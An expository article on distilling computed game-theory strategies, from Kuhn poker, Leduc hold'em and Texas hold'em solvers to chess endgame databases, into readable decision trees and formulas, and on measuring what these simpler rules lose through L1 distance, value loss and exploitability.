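# Turning computed game strategies into rules people can read

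## Computed strategies and why they are hard to read

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Poker players, bidders in an auction and rival companies all face such decisions. A mathematician can work out good play by hand in small cases. For larger ones, researchers either run a solver or train an AI player over a very large number of practice games. A solver is a program that computes an equilibrium, or a close approximation to one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both methods usually produce a file containing either a table, sometimes with trillions of rows, or a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights.

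In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) described the strategies of the strongest poker programs as "massive binary files". A computer can play from such a file, but a person can't use it to play or to learn why the play is good. Ganzfried and Yusuf looked for rules that someone with an ordinary memory could follow.

Researchers compute strategies for games such as poker, chess and Go. They also compute them for models in which the players represent, for example, a government and its taxpayers in a simulated economy, or AI companies choosing between speed and caution. People who build these models want to learn from the computed strategy rather than win a match, and a strategy that nobody can read doesn't help them much.

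### The basic terms

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, two players have three actions each. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 if they tie. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Kuhn poker is a slightly richer example. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn simplified poker enough to compute every optimal strategy for both players. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either checks (adds nothing) or bets one chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 can either check, and the higher card wins the pot, or bet one chip. A player facing a bet either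 folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation the agent can observe. A *strategy* is a player's policy for a whole game. In Kuhn poker, "bet with a king, otherwise check" is a policy for player 1's opening move, but a full strategy must also cover what player 1 does if player 2 bets after a check.

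An *information set* contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to act. If player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 1 may have the jack or the king, and player 2 has to respond the same way to both. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six per player, because each of the three possible cards can occur in two betting situations.

A player using a *mixed strategy* picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. Good play in rock-paper-scissors has to be random, because anyone who always throws rock soon loses to paper. A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against the strategies the other players are using. Against someone who throws rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, the best response is paper, which on average wins 0.6 and loses 0.2 per round, for a profit of 0.4.

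In an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players throw each shape a third of the time. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to betray the other. The only equilibrium is for both to betray, and each then serves three years, although each would serve only one if both stayed silent. A model of two AI developers choosing between speed and caution can have the same structure.

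All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same average payoff, the *value* of the game. That makes it possible to score a single strategy. Its *exploitability* is the payoff that a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, write this for a strategy σ as

exploitability(σ) = (opponent's payoff from a best response to σ) − (opponent's payoff at equilibrium).

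The 60% rock player has an exploitability of 0.4. In Kuhn poker, a player who folds to every bet loses one chip per hand to an opponent who always bets. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Some papers report the sum over both players, called NashConv, and others report the average, so their figures differ by a factor of two.

A strategy with zero exploitability is safe against any opponent, but it may win little from a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing on average against the player who throws rock 60% of the time, while always throwing paper earns an average of 0.4 per round. But an opponent who notices that a player always throws paper can win every round by throwing scissors.

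### How programs compute strategies

The usual tool for small zero-sum games is *linear programming*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of the player's actions and a guaranteed payoff v. The program maximises v, with one constraint for each action the opponent might take. In rock-paper-scissors, the constraint for an opponent who throws rock is P(paper) − P(scissors) ≥ v. The other two constraints have the same form, and v reaches its maximum of 0 only when each action has probability 1/3. Ganzfried and Yusuf use this method to solve a poker game with ten cards and 31 possible bet sizes, and the output for player 1 is a list of 310 probabilities. Nearly all are zero, and the rest fit in seven lines. When every deal is equally likely, player 1 bets 0.1 with card 7, 0.3 with card 8, 0.6 with card 9 and 1.8 with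 card 10. Player 1 never bets with cards 3 to 6, always bluffs with card 1, and bluffs about one time in three with card 2. Each bluff is the same size as a bet player 1 makes with one of the strong cards, so the amount alone never reveals the bluff.

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) handles much larger games. Regret is the extra payoff another action would have brought. If a player throws rock against paper and loses 1, the regret for paper is 1 because it would have tied, and the regret for scissors is 2 because it would have won. Regret matching chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret, so here it would choose scissors two times in three and paper one time in three. CFR keeps a separate tally of regrets at every information set. It values each action as if the player had deliberately played to reach that point, which is why the method is called "counterfactual".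 Two copies of the procedure play each other repeatedly, and their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) state in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* that if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

CFR produces a lookup table with one row per information set. For Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, that means 936 rows, or 288 if the table treats the two copies of each card as the same. Caen and colleagues ran a million iterations on this game and brought the exploitability below one millionth. Tammelin and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game that people actually play. It has more than 10¹³ information sets even after merging hands that differ only in their suits, so reading the table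 at one row per second would take over 300,000 years. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors, and compression reduced the storage from 262 tebibytes to 10.9.

*Self-play reinforcement learning* does not use the table. Reinforcement learning trains a network to pick actions by trial and error, adjusting its weights to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where everything is visible. With hidden information, it can cycle, as when a learner moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock because it keeps countering its own previous strategy.

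The output is a set of weights, and their number depends more on the designer than on the game. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a Kuhn poker player partly through self-play. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, but the last stage of their player has two layers of 128 units, with 16,384 connections between those layers alone. (The player also uses the record of earlier hands to exploit weak opponents, which an equilibrium table does not do.) No weight belongs to any particular situation, so a reader cannot look up a situation as they could in a table.

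*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) build up a population of policies for each player. In every round the program plays all current policies against one another, enters the average payoffs in a table, and solves that table as a small game in its own right. It then trains a best response to the resulting mixture and adds it to the population. Murphy works through rock-paper-scissors:

- Player 1 starts with rock alone and player 2 with paper alone. Player 1's best response is scissors, so that goes in.
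- Player 2 answers scissors with rock. Each player now has two policies and mixes them at two thirds and one third.
- Player 1 does best against that mixture with paper, and player 2 then adds scissors. Both populations are complete, and the solution is equal thirds.

PSRO returns the populations and the mixing probabilities. In a large game, each member is normally a whole network, so fifty rounds can produce fifty networks per player. To play the strategy, a player draws one of them at random before the game starts. The members can also be pieces of code.

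These methods have their strongest guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing an equilibrium of a general game, even one with only two players, belongs to a class of problems for which researchers expect no efficient algorithm. A game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case the output depends partly on which one the program happens to reach. These problems matter for models of competing AI developers, which are not zero-sum because both sides can lose at once.

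### A whole equilibrium in four lines

Kuhn poker has a short complete solution. In it, player 1 can choose any number from 0 to 1/3 for *a*.

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens | bet with probability *a* | check | bet with probability 3*a* |
| Player 1 checked, player 2 bet | fold | call with probability *a* + 1/3 | call |
| Player 2 after a check | bet with probability 1/3 | check | bet |
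| Player 2 after a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

The twelve cells are the twelve information sets. The fractions arise because, in any mixed equilibrium, a player randomises only between actions that earn the same, so each player's probabilities have to make the opponent indifferent. When player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet after checking, folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. Player 2 always bets the king and bets the jack with some probability b, so calling earns (2b − 2)/(1 + b) on average. Setting this equal to −1, the result of folding, gives b = 1/3. Player 1 would always call if player 2 bluffed more often than this, and always fold if player 2 bluffed less often.

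The value to player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand, which is easiest to check when *a* = 0. Over the six equally likely deals, player 1 earns on average −1 and −1 with the jack, 2/3 and −4/3 with the queen, and 4/3 and 1 with the king. These add up to −1/3, so the average per deal is −1/18. Acting first is a disadvantage for every choice of *a*.

Before he found the short version, Kuhn worked with pure strategies, complete plans that fix one action for every situation. He counted 27 for player 1 and 64 for player 2. After discarding the plans that can never help, he found twelve basic optimal mixtures for player 1. One of them follows three different plans with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. He then rewrote all twelve as probabilities of betting in each situation, which changed only the notation, and found that they lay on a single line, the one that *a* traces in the table.

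The short rule also works only for this exact game. Kuhn varied the size of the bet relative to the ante. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, player 1 should never open with a bet, even with the king. If the bet is exactly twice the ante, there is a solution without randomness, and the game's value is 0. A reader who applied the table above to a game with bigger bets would bluff when it no longer pays.

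Leduc hold'em is only one step more complex, but its strategy is already much harder to read. Murgoci and colleagues print the 18 rows for its first betting round. The player who opens bets 7.4% of the time with a jack, 74.4% with a queen and 75.4% with a king. Facing an opening bet with a jack, the other player folds 81.9% of the time, calls 12.6% and raises 5.5%. Nobody could guess these figures from the rules of the game, and the rows don't show which figures matter. For the second round, the paper omits the rows and says that players bet hard with a pair and otherwise fold or bluff depending on the strength of the card. This is roughly a readable rule, but the paper doesn't estimate how much a player would lose by following it.

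### Readable forms, and two ways to reach them

Researchers who want something more exact than a verbal summary mostly use one of three forms. A *decision tree* is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. For player 2 facing a bet in Kuhn poker, the first question is whether the card is a king. If it is, player 2 calls. If not, the next question is whether it is a queen. If it is, player 2 calls one time in three. In all other cases, player 2 folds. A *formula* suits quantities that change together, as in player 1's rule to bet the king three times as often as the jack. A *program* can contain both and can also keep counts, repeat steps or store what happened in earlier rounds, but it is harder to follow.

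One way to get such a rule is to train a simple model to copy a finished strategy, which machine-learning researchers call *distillation*. Ganzfried and Yusuf did this by solving 100,000 versions of their ten-card game, each with different odds for the cards, and training decision trees on the solutions. Copying turns a hard game problem into an ordinary prediction problem, for which good tools exist. But it needs a solution to start from, and the simpler model is usually trained to match that solution rather than to win.

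The alternative is to search only among readable strategies from the start. The researcher fixes a form, such as all trees with at most eight questions, and looks for the one that plays best. This doesn't require an unreadable strategy to imitate, and candidates can be scored directly by their payoff. The search tends to take a lot of computation, since every candidate has to play the game, and a small edit to a tree or a program can change its behaviour abruptly. People did this by hand before they automated it. Ganzfried and Yusuf describe earlier work by Ankenman and Chen, who assumed a simple shape for the equilibrium of a small poker game and then solved equations for its unknown values.

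The two routes can lead to different rules when the readable form cannot express the computed strategy. Suppose a tree may name only one action per situation. A tree that copies player 2's computed play with the queen would use the more likely action and fold to every bet. A direct search would compare how much a best-responding opponent gains if player 2 always folds and if player 2 always calls, then choose the action that lets the opponent gain less.

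## Measuring what a simpler rule loses

In Kuhn poker, always folding the queen to a bet is a simpler rule for player 2 than the equilibrium strategy, but probably a worse one. To measure how much worse, researchers compare either the rule's actions or its payoffs with those of the computed strategy. Comparing actions measures *fidelity*. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, even in a game this small.

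### Comparing actions

Write σ for the computed strategy and r for the simpler rule. σ(a|s) and r(a|s) are the probabilities they give to action a in information set s. Each information set has a weight w(s), and the weights add up to 1. The crudest measure of fidelity is the share of situations in which both have the same likeliest action:

agreement(r, σ) = Σₛ w(s) × [1 if r and σ have the same likeliest action at s, otherwise 0]

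This works well for chess, where good play doesn't need randomness. When σ is a mixed strategy, agreement treats an action with a probability of 51% like one with 99%. The *L1 distance* adds up the differences between the probabilities instead:

L1(r, σ) = Σₛ w(s) Σₐ |r(a|s) − σ(a|s)|

The L1 distance between two strategies runs from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they never choose the same action. Half of this distance is the share of probability that the rule puts on the wrong actions. If the equilibrium bets one time in three and the rule never bets, the distance in that situation is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and a third of the probability is misplaced.

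Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, trained decision trees to copy a solver for no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes. They divide the L1 distance by the number of actions, so their figures are smaller than undivided distances. Their most readable tree has a distance of 0.087, which with three actions means that about 13% of the probability is on the wrong actions. They also asked language models to predict the solver's mixtures using explanations drawn from the tree. In 230 cases the models correctly named the solver's most likely action whichever explanation they received, so agreement on that action doesn't show which explanation worked better. The distance in those cases was 0.125 with one kind of explanation and 0.076 with a fuller one.

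Both measures depend on the weight given to each situation. With equal weights, a situation that comes up once in a million hands counts as much as the opening move. Weighting situations by how often they occur at equilibrium fixes this, but gives no weight to those that equilibrium play never reaches, where some rules fail badly. Neither weighting accounts for the stakes, so a misplayed hand counts the same in a tiny pot as in a huge one.

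### Comparing payoffs

*Value loss* is the payoff a player gives up by using r instead of σ against a fixed opponent τ:

value loss(r, τ) = u(σ, τ) − u(r, τ)

Here u is the player's average payoff. Researchers estimate it by playing many games, or compute it exactly if the game is small. Wang and colleagues computed it for a small version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. This version has 3,072 information sets. Against a near-equilibrium opponent, their tree lost 0.081 per game in one seat and 0.035 in the other, where a win is worth 1 and a defeat −1.

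A cheaper variant, the *local value gap*, looks at one decision at a time. It uses the solver's own estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth if everyone follows the solver afterwards:

gap(s) = Σₐ [σ(a|s) − r(a|s)] × Q(s, a)

But the actions that a player mixes at equilibrium all have the same expected payoff, so a rule can choose among them with probabilities far from the right ones and still have a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use the L1 distance to choose between versions of their tree, and use the gap only to guard against mistakes that lose a lot.

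The same measure can also miss losses when a whole strategy is simplified. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) studied *purification*, which replaces every mixture of actions with its most likely action. They proved that purifying a strategy does not lower its expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent if the strategy uses only actions that appear in the player's equilibrium mixture.

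Value loss also depends on the opponent, and it can be negative, meaning the simpler rule does better. Ganzfried and colleagues entered two versions of one program in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. One purified its strategy completely, while the other only dropped actions with a probability below 15%. The purified version won the event for total winnings and did better than the other against every opponent but one. Few of those opponents adapted to exploit weaknesses, though. Of the 17 programs whose designers had described them, 15 played a fixed strategy throughout. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) adds that results from such a pool can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so adding a player can change the ranking.

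Exploitability, defined in the previous section, measures a rule against the worst possible opponent instead of a chosen one. It assumes that the opponent knows the rule exactly and can work out the best reply. This assumption is pessimistic for a strategy stored in a secret binary file, but much less so for a rule published for people to read.

Exploitability doesn't show how hard a strategy is to beat. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the example of two chess players, one strong but beatable and one who always resigns. Both lose to a best response, so they have the same exploitability. Computing an exact best response also requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead used search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent against a fixed strategy, and exploited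 an AlphaZero agent this way. This method gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more. A failed attempt to exploit a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is safe.

The exploitability of a simplified strategy is hard to guess from the size of the change. Ganzfried and colleagues measured it in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand for two programs that play Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Purification raised the figure for one program from 235 to 437, but lowered it for the other from 464 to 350. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. Both programs had solved a coarser version of the game, in which they treated many different hands as the same. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that some of the exact probabilities suited only that coarser version, so rounding them removed errors as well as useful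 randomness.

### Rounding the Kuhn equilibrium

At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, player 2 bets the jack after a check and calls a bet with the queen, each one time in three. If player 2 always takes the most likely action instead, both plays disappear, and player 2 bets or calls with the king and otherwise checks or folds.

This king-only rule chooses the most likely equilibrium action in all six of player 2's information sets, so agreement is 100%. The L1 distance is 2/3 in two of the sets and zero in the other four, for an average of 2/9. The value loss is zero against any of player 1's equilibrium strategies, because player 2 was indifferent between the actions in the two sets where the rule changed the strategy.

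Player 1 can do better than the equilibrium, however:

- With the jack, player 1 should bet. Player 2 folds the queen, which wins 1, and calls with the king, which loses 2, for an average of −1/2. Checking would lose 1 either way.
- With the queen, player 1 should check. If player 2 has the jack, both check and player 1 wins 1. If player 2 has the king, player 2 bets, and player 1 can safely fold and lose 1, since a bet now always means a king. The average is 0, whereas betting would earn −1/2.
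- With the king, player 1 wins 1 by betting or checking, because player 2 never puts in another chip with a lower card.

Player 1 wins an average of (−1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 of an ante per hand. The value of the game to player 1 is −1/18, so player 2 should be winning 1/18 per hand but is losing 1/6. The exploitability is therefore 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of an ante per hand, which equals the L1 distance only by coincidence.

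Player 1 gains from both omissions. At equilibrium, player 1 earns −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king. Because player 2 no longer calls with the queen, player 1 can bluff with the jack and earn 1/2 more. Because player 2 no longer bluffs, player 1 can fold the queen to any bet and earn 1/3 more. With the king, player 1 earns 1/6 less because player 2 never calls.

Removing randomness can lose much less than this. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a player can replace a mixed strategy with a well-chosen one that uses no randomness and lose almost nothing, whatever the other players do. Roughly, the player's private information has to vary finely enough to substitute for random choices. A three-card deck is too small for this, but with a thousand cards, player 2 could always bluff with certain low cards and never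 with the other low cards, and the opponent would see bluffs about as often as when player 2 randomized.

### Measures of size

Researchers usually measure a decision tree by its number of *leaves*, the endpoints where the tree gives an action or a mixture, and its *depth*, the largest number of questions on the way to a leaf. Depth limits the work needed for a single decision, while the number of leaves is a better indication of how hard the whole tree is to learn. The size of a formula is its number of *nodes*, counting each number, variable and operation, so *a* + 1/3 has three. Researchers usually measure programs in lines of code, although one line can call a function that contains thousands more.

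*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write the rule in an agreed code. We can use it to compare a tree with a program, but the result depends on the code. For example, poker rules are shorter in a language with a built-in command for ranking hands.

In card games, researchers also count how many kinds of hand a strategy distinguishes. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) sorts hands into 20, 50 or 100 groups, plays every hand in a group the same way, and computes a best response in the original game to measure how much the grouping weakens the strategy.

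These counts leave out the work of obtaining the inputs. Wang and colleagues' most readable tree has only about 700 adjustable numbers and uses five quantities per question, but a person at a poker table couldn't apply it because some of those quantities, such as the hand's expected winnings, come from the solver. Size is at best a stand-in for simulatability, which researchers have to test with people.

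### Trading loss against size

A rule is a poor choice if another candidate is smaller without losing more, or loses less without being larger. The remaining rules form the *Pareto front*.

Wang and colleagues report enough models to draw a Pareto front of parameter count against L1 distance. Three models are on it: a 700-parameter tree with a distance of 0.087, a tree with about 19,000 parameters and a distance of 0.031, and a neural network with 502,000 parameters and a distance of 0.021. Three plainer networks with 41,000, 107,000 and 238,000 parameters are off the front. Their distances are between 0.045 and 0.098, so the 19,000-parameter tree is smaller and has a lower distance than any of them.

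A researcher can pick a point on the front by fixing the largest acceptable loss and taking the smallest rule that stays within it. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. A researcher can also fix the largest size users can handle and minimise the loss. Without either limit, people tend to look for a bend in the curve, after which extra size reduces the loss only slightly. Going from 700 to 19,000 parameters lowers the distance above by 0.056, but going from 19,000 to 502,000 lowers it by only another 0.010. A computer can automate the choice by minimising loss + λ × size, where λ is the weight given to size. This can skip points where the front is not convex, and somebody still has to choose λ.

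The front depends on how loss is measured, and Kuhn poker is small enough to show this exactly. Under the one-in-three rule, which also has only one question, the player always bets or calls with the king and does so one time in three with any other card. The table compares four rules for player 2. The L1 distances use equal weights, and payoffs are in antes per hand.

| Rule for player 2 | Leaves | Agreement | L1 distance | Loss against equilibrium player 1 | Exploitability |
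|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet or call | 1 | 33% | 10/9 | 1/6 | 7/18 |
| King-only rule | 2 | 100% | 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 |
| One-in-three rule | 2 | 100% | 2/9 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Full equilibrium | 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The king-only and one-in-three rules have the same size, agreement and L1 distance. The king-only rule does better against an equilibrium opponent, because the one-in-three rule sometimes makes the mistake of betting the queen after a check or calling with the jack. Against a best response, however, the king-only rule loses four times as much as the one-in-three rule. The king-only rule is therefore not on the Pareto front if loss is measured by exploitability, but it is the best of the four if loss is measured against an equilibrium opponent. In that case even the full equilibrium is not on the front, because it is larger than the king-only rule and no better.

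Larger experiments have the same problem. Wang and colleagues built another 19,000-parameter tree, which they pushed towards using fewer inputs. Its L1 distance is worse than the 238,000-parameter network's (0.057 against 0.045), but its local value gap is smaller (0.21% of the pot against 0.26%). In two poker endgames small enough to solve completely, their trees' exploitability was between two and about three and a half times their loss against a fixed opponent.

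So the measure should depend on how people will use the rule. Loss against fixed opponents is reasonable if the opponents are known and unlikely to adapt, but exploitability is safer if they can study the rule. For cases in between, Milec and colleagues describe a method that assumes a known opponent with probability p and a worst-case opponent otherwise. Varying p traces a Pareto front of winnings against exploitability. A search for new rules can also use several measures. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate scores for each program and picks one of those scores at random when choosing which program to modify next, so that programs with different compromises survive.

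### When there is more than one strategy to copy

Using fidelity as a measure assumes that there is one right strategy to compare with, but player 1 in Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each *a* between 0 and 1/3. When holding the king, player 1 never opens with a bet if *a* = 0 and always does if *a* = 1/3. These two strategies also differ on whether to call with the queen more than half the time. They agree on the likeliest action in only four of six information sets, and their average L1 distance is 5/9, yet both have an exploitability of zero. An exact equilibrium can therefore score much worse on agreement than the king-only rule.

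The ambiguity does not harm payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. *Student of Games* (2021) states that equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable: if (A₁, A₂) and (B₁, B₂) are equilibria, so are (A₁, B₂) and (B₁, A₂). A player can also toss a coin before the game and follow A₁ or B₁ throughout. Averaging the two strategies' tables row by row is riskier. Suppose A₁ never reaches some situation, so its row for that situation can contain anything, while B₁ reaches it often. The row-by-row average would sometimes reach the situation and then follow A₁'s meaningless entry half the time. A safe average has to weight each strategy's row by how often the player's own choices under that strategy lead to the situation.

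Outside these games, mixing equilibria can sharply reduce payoffs. Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each earns 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. "All drive left" and "all drive right" are both equilibria, and each driver earns 1 in either. If the drivers instead average the two, each independently picking left or right with equal probability, they choose the same side half the time and each earns 1/2 on average.

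Exploitability, which *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games, doesn't solve this. The usual extension is NashConv, the sum over all players of what each could gain by deviating alone:

NashConv(r) = Σᵢ [max over r′ of uᵢ(r′, others follow r) − uᵢ(r)]

For the two drivers, the gain from deviating is zero, since neither side of the road is better against somebody who picks at random. The blended rule therefore passes the test even though it halves their payoffs. In games like this, a researcher has to report the payoffs as well as the gains from deviating.

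Games with more than two players have similar problems even if the payoffs add up to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains that this is because any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, player 2 can move winnings between the other two by changing one probability, and all three strategies remain in equilibrium.

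This matters most when researchers fit one rule to the solutions of many games, as Ganzfried and Yusuf did with their 100,000 poker variants. In a thousand road games that differ slightly in traffic and visibility, a solver might arbitrarily return "left" for half and "right" for the other half. A tree trained on these solutions would either predict 50% everywhere or learn a false connection between visibility and the side of the road. More data wouldn't help, because every solution in the data is correct. Researchers can avoid the problem by making the solver choose the same kind of equilibrium each time, such as the one nearest to the solution of the neighbouring game, or by sorting the solutions into families and fitting a separate rule to each. They can also score candidate rules by payoff, which removes the need to match any particular solution, provided they score all players' rules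 together.

### How simple a near-equilibrium can be

Some games have only complicated equilibria, in which a player has to randomise over every available action. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, showed that accepting a small loss makes much simpler strategies possible. Scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. An *ε-equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, and the *support* of a strategy is the set of actions it uses. For every equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each, there is an ε-equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs in which each player picks uniformly from a list of k actions, repeats allowed, as long as

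k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²

The proof works by drawing k actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and putting them in a list. The list's average payoff against any fixed action of the opponent is probably close to the original strategy's. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as k grows, and there are only n deviations per player to check. With k as above, the chances of all possible large errors add up to less than 1, so at least one pair of lists must have no large error.

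With a million actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives lists of about 16,600 entries. Each entry takes 20 bits, so the strategy fits in about 41 kilobytes. With a trillion actions, the lists only double in length. With a thousand actions, however, the formula gives about 8,300 entries, which is more than the number of actions, so the theorem doesn't help.

Matching equilibrium payoffs takes fewer entries than resisting deviations. If the players only want to earn nearly what they would at equilibrium, and trust each other not to deviate, Lipton and colleagues show that k ≥ 5/ε² is enough. For ε = 0.1 that is 500 entries, however many actions there are. The other formula includes a logarithm because its strategies must also resist every possible deviation.

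*Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2013) cites a result by Ingo Althöfer that some two-player games have no good approximate equilibrium with a support smaller than a constant times log n. Very loose approximations are an exception, and for ε = 1/2 two actions are enough. Player 1 picks any action i, player 2 plays the best response j to it, and player 1 mixes i equally with the best response to j. Each player then does as well as possible at least half of the time.

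With more players, the list in the original theorem grows with the square of their number. Babichenko reduced this to roughly proportional growth, and *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* reduced it further, to the logarithm of the number of players plus the logarithm of the number of actions. Lipton and colleagues also show that a player has an exact equilibrium strategy with at most k + 1 actions if the opponent's payoff table has rank k, meaning that all its rows are combinations of k of them. The table for rock-paper-scissors has rank 2, so the limit is three actions, and its equilibrium uses all three.

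These theorems limit how many actions a player has to mix, but that doesn't guarantee a readable strategy. In a game with several moves, each "action" is a complete plan for every situation. A game with 1,000 information sets and two choices in each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives a list of about 830,000 plans, while the ordinary table of probabilities for the same game has 1,000 rows.

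## Exact rules for solved board games

In chess and Connect Four, both players see the whole board, so neither needs to randomise. With perfect play on both sides, every position is a definite win, draw or loss. Once a computer has worked out those results, a researcher can test a simple rule on every position and count its mistakes.

### Three degrees of solution

The usual terms for how completely a game has been solved come from *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis.

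An *ultra-weak* solution gives only the result from the starting position. One exists for Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy too, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Hex has no draws, so the first player must have one. But this argument doesn't show which moves win.

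A *weak* solution adds a method for getting that result from the start, whatever the opponent does. A *strong* solution covers every legal position, including those that a player reaches only by blundering.

A weak solution can be far smaller because it needs only one move for its player in each position, although it must cover every move by the opponent. If seven moves are always available, the first four moves of a game can be played in 7⁴ = 2,401 ways. If the solution fixes the first player's moves, only 7² = 49 remain.

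### Learning rules from chess endings

An endgame database is a strong solution for chess positions with a few given pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from positions where the game is over. In the 1970s, these databases gave machine-learning researchers a complete set of correct answers to learn from. Donald Michie, who promoted this work at the University of Edinburgh, wanted rules within the "human window", meaning simple enough for people to follow.

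Ross Quinlan developed the tree-learning program ID3 in 1979 and applied it to king and rook against king and knight. The task was to recognise positions that were lost within two or three plies (a ply is one move by one player). A person first writes a list of yes-or-no questions about the position, called *attributes*, and ID3 receives only the answers. It builds a decision tree from a small sample of positions, tests the tree on all the others, and adds some of the exceptions to the sample. It repeats this until the tree is correct for every position. If two positions have the same answers but different results, the attributes can't distinguish them, and a person has to improve the attributes.

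According to Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Quinlan's rules ran five times as fast as the best ones written by people. But he complained that rules learned this way tended to be opaque. In his remedy, *structured induction*, a chess expert first divides the problem into smaller ones. ID3 then learns a small tree for each, and each finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above it. He judged the method successful if a person could both understand the rule and apply it mentally to any position.

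Shapiro began with king and pawn against king, which has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. A 1977 program had classified them all correctly using 48 rules that nobody could understand. Shapiro's version has six trees of 7 to 20 nodes each, counting questions and outcomes, and also classifies every position correctly. In the top tree, the reader answers up to six questions in a row, and Black loses if any answer is yes. The first question is whether the pawn can safely reach the far side without its king having to move. The tree for this question has 17 nodes, some of which only deal with rare exceptions. Removing two of its questions leaves 13 nodes, and the tree still classifies 99.998% of its positions correctly.

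Shapiro's second ending was harder. White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, on the square a7, against a king and rook. The chess masters he consulted thought that people could never work out a complete set of rules for it by themselves, because experts can't consciously examine most of what they know. The top tree sorts all 209,718 positions with White to move into "won" and "not won":

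| Question, in order | If yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the promotion? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is it stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Can Black prepare a skewer (an attack on the king that exposes the piece behind it)? | not won | 101 |
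| None of these | won | 108,434 |

The question about delays is itself a tree, with further trees below it. The whole rule has nine trees and 108 nodes, and no tree uses more than seven attributes. The node count understates the complexity, because the basic attributes are pieces of code that average about fifteen statements each. The questions about stalemate and the skewer together settle only 149 positions, so a reader who skipped both would still be right 99.93% of the time.

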